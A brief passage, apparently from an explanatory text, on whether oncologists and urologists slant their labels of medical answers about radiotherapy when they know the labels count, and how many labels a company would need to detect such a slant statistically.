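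Raters who know that their labels count might also read more carefully, which could change the results even if nobody slanted their labels. But more careful reading should bring the two specialties closer together, or at least not push them apart. If oncologists became more favourable to radiotherapy when their labels counted, and urologists became less favourable, strategic labelling would be the more likely explanation.

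The company could afford such a test for a large slant, but detecting a small one would be expensive. If oncologists otherwise approve about half the answers, the company would need roughly 170 independent labels from oncologists in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 15 percentage points, and about 1,600 per group for a shift of five points. In practice it would need more, because labels from the same doctor are not independent.
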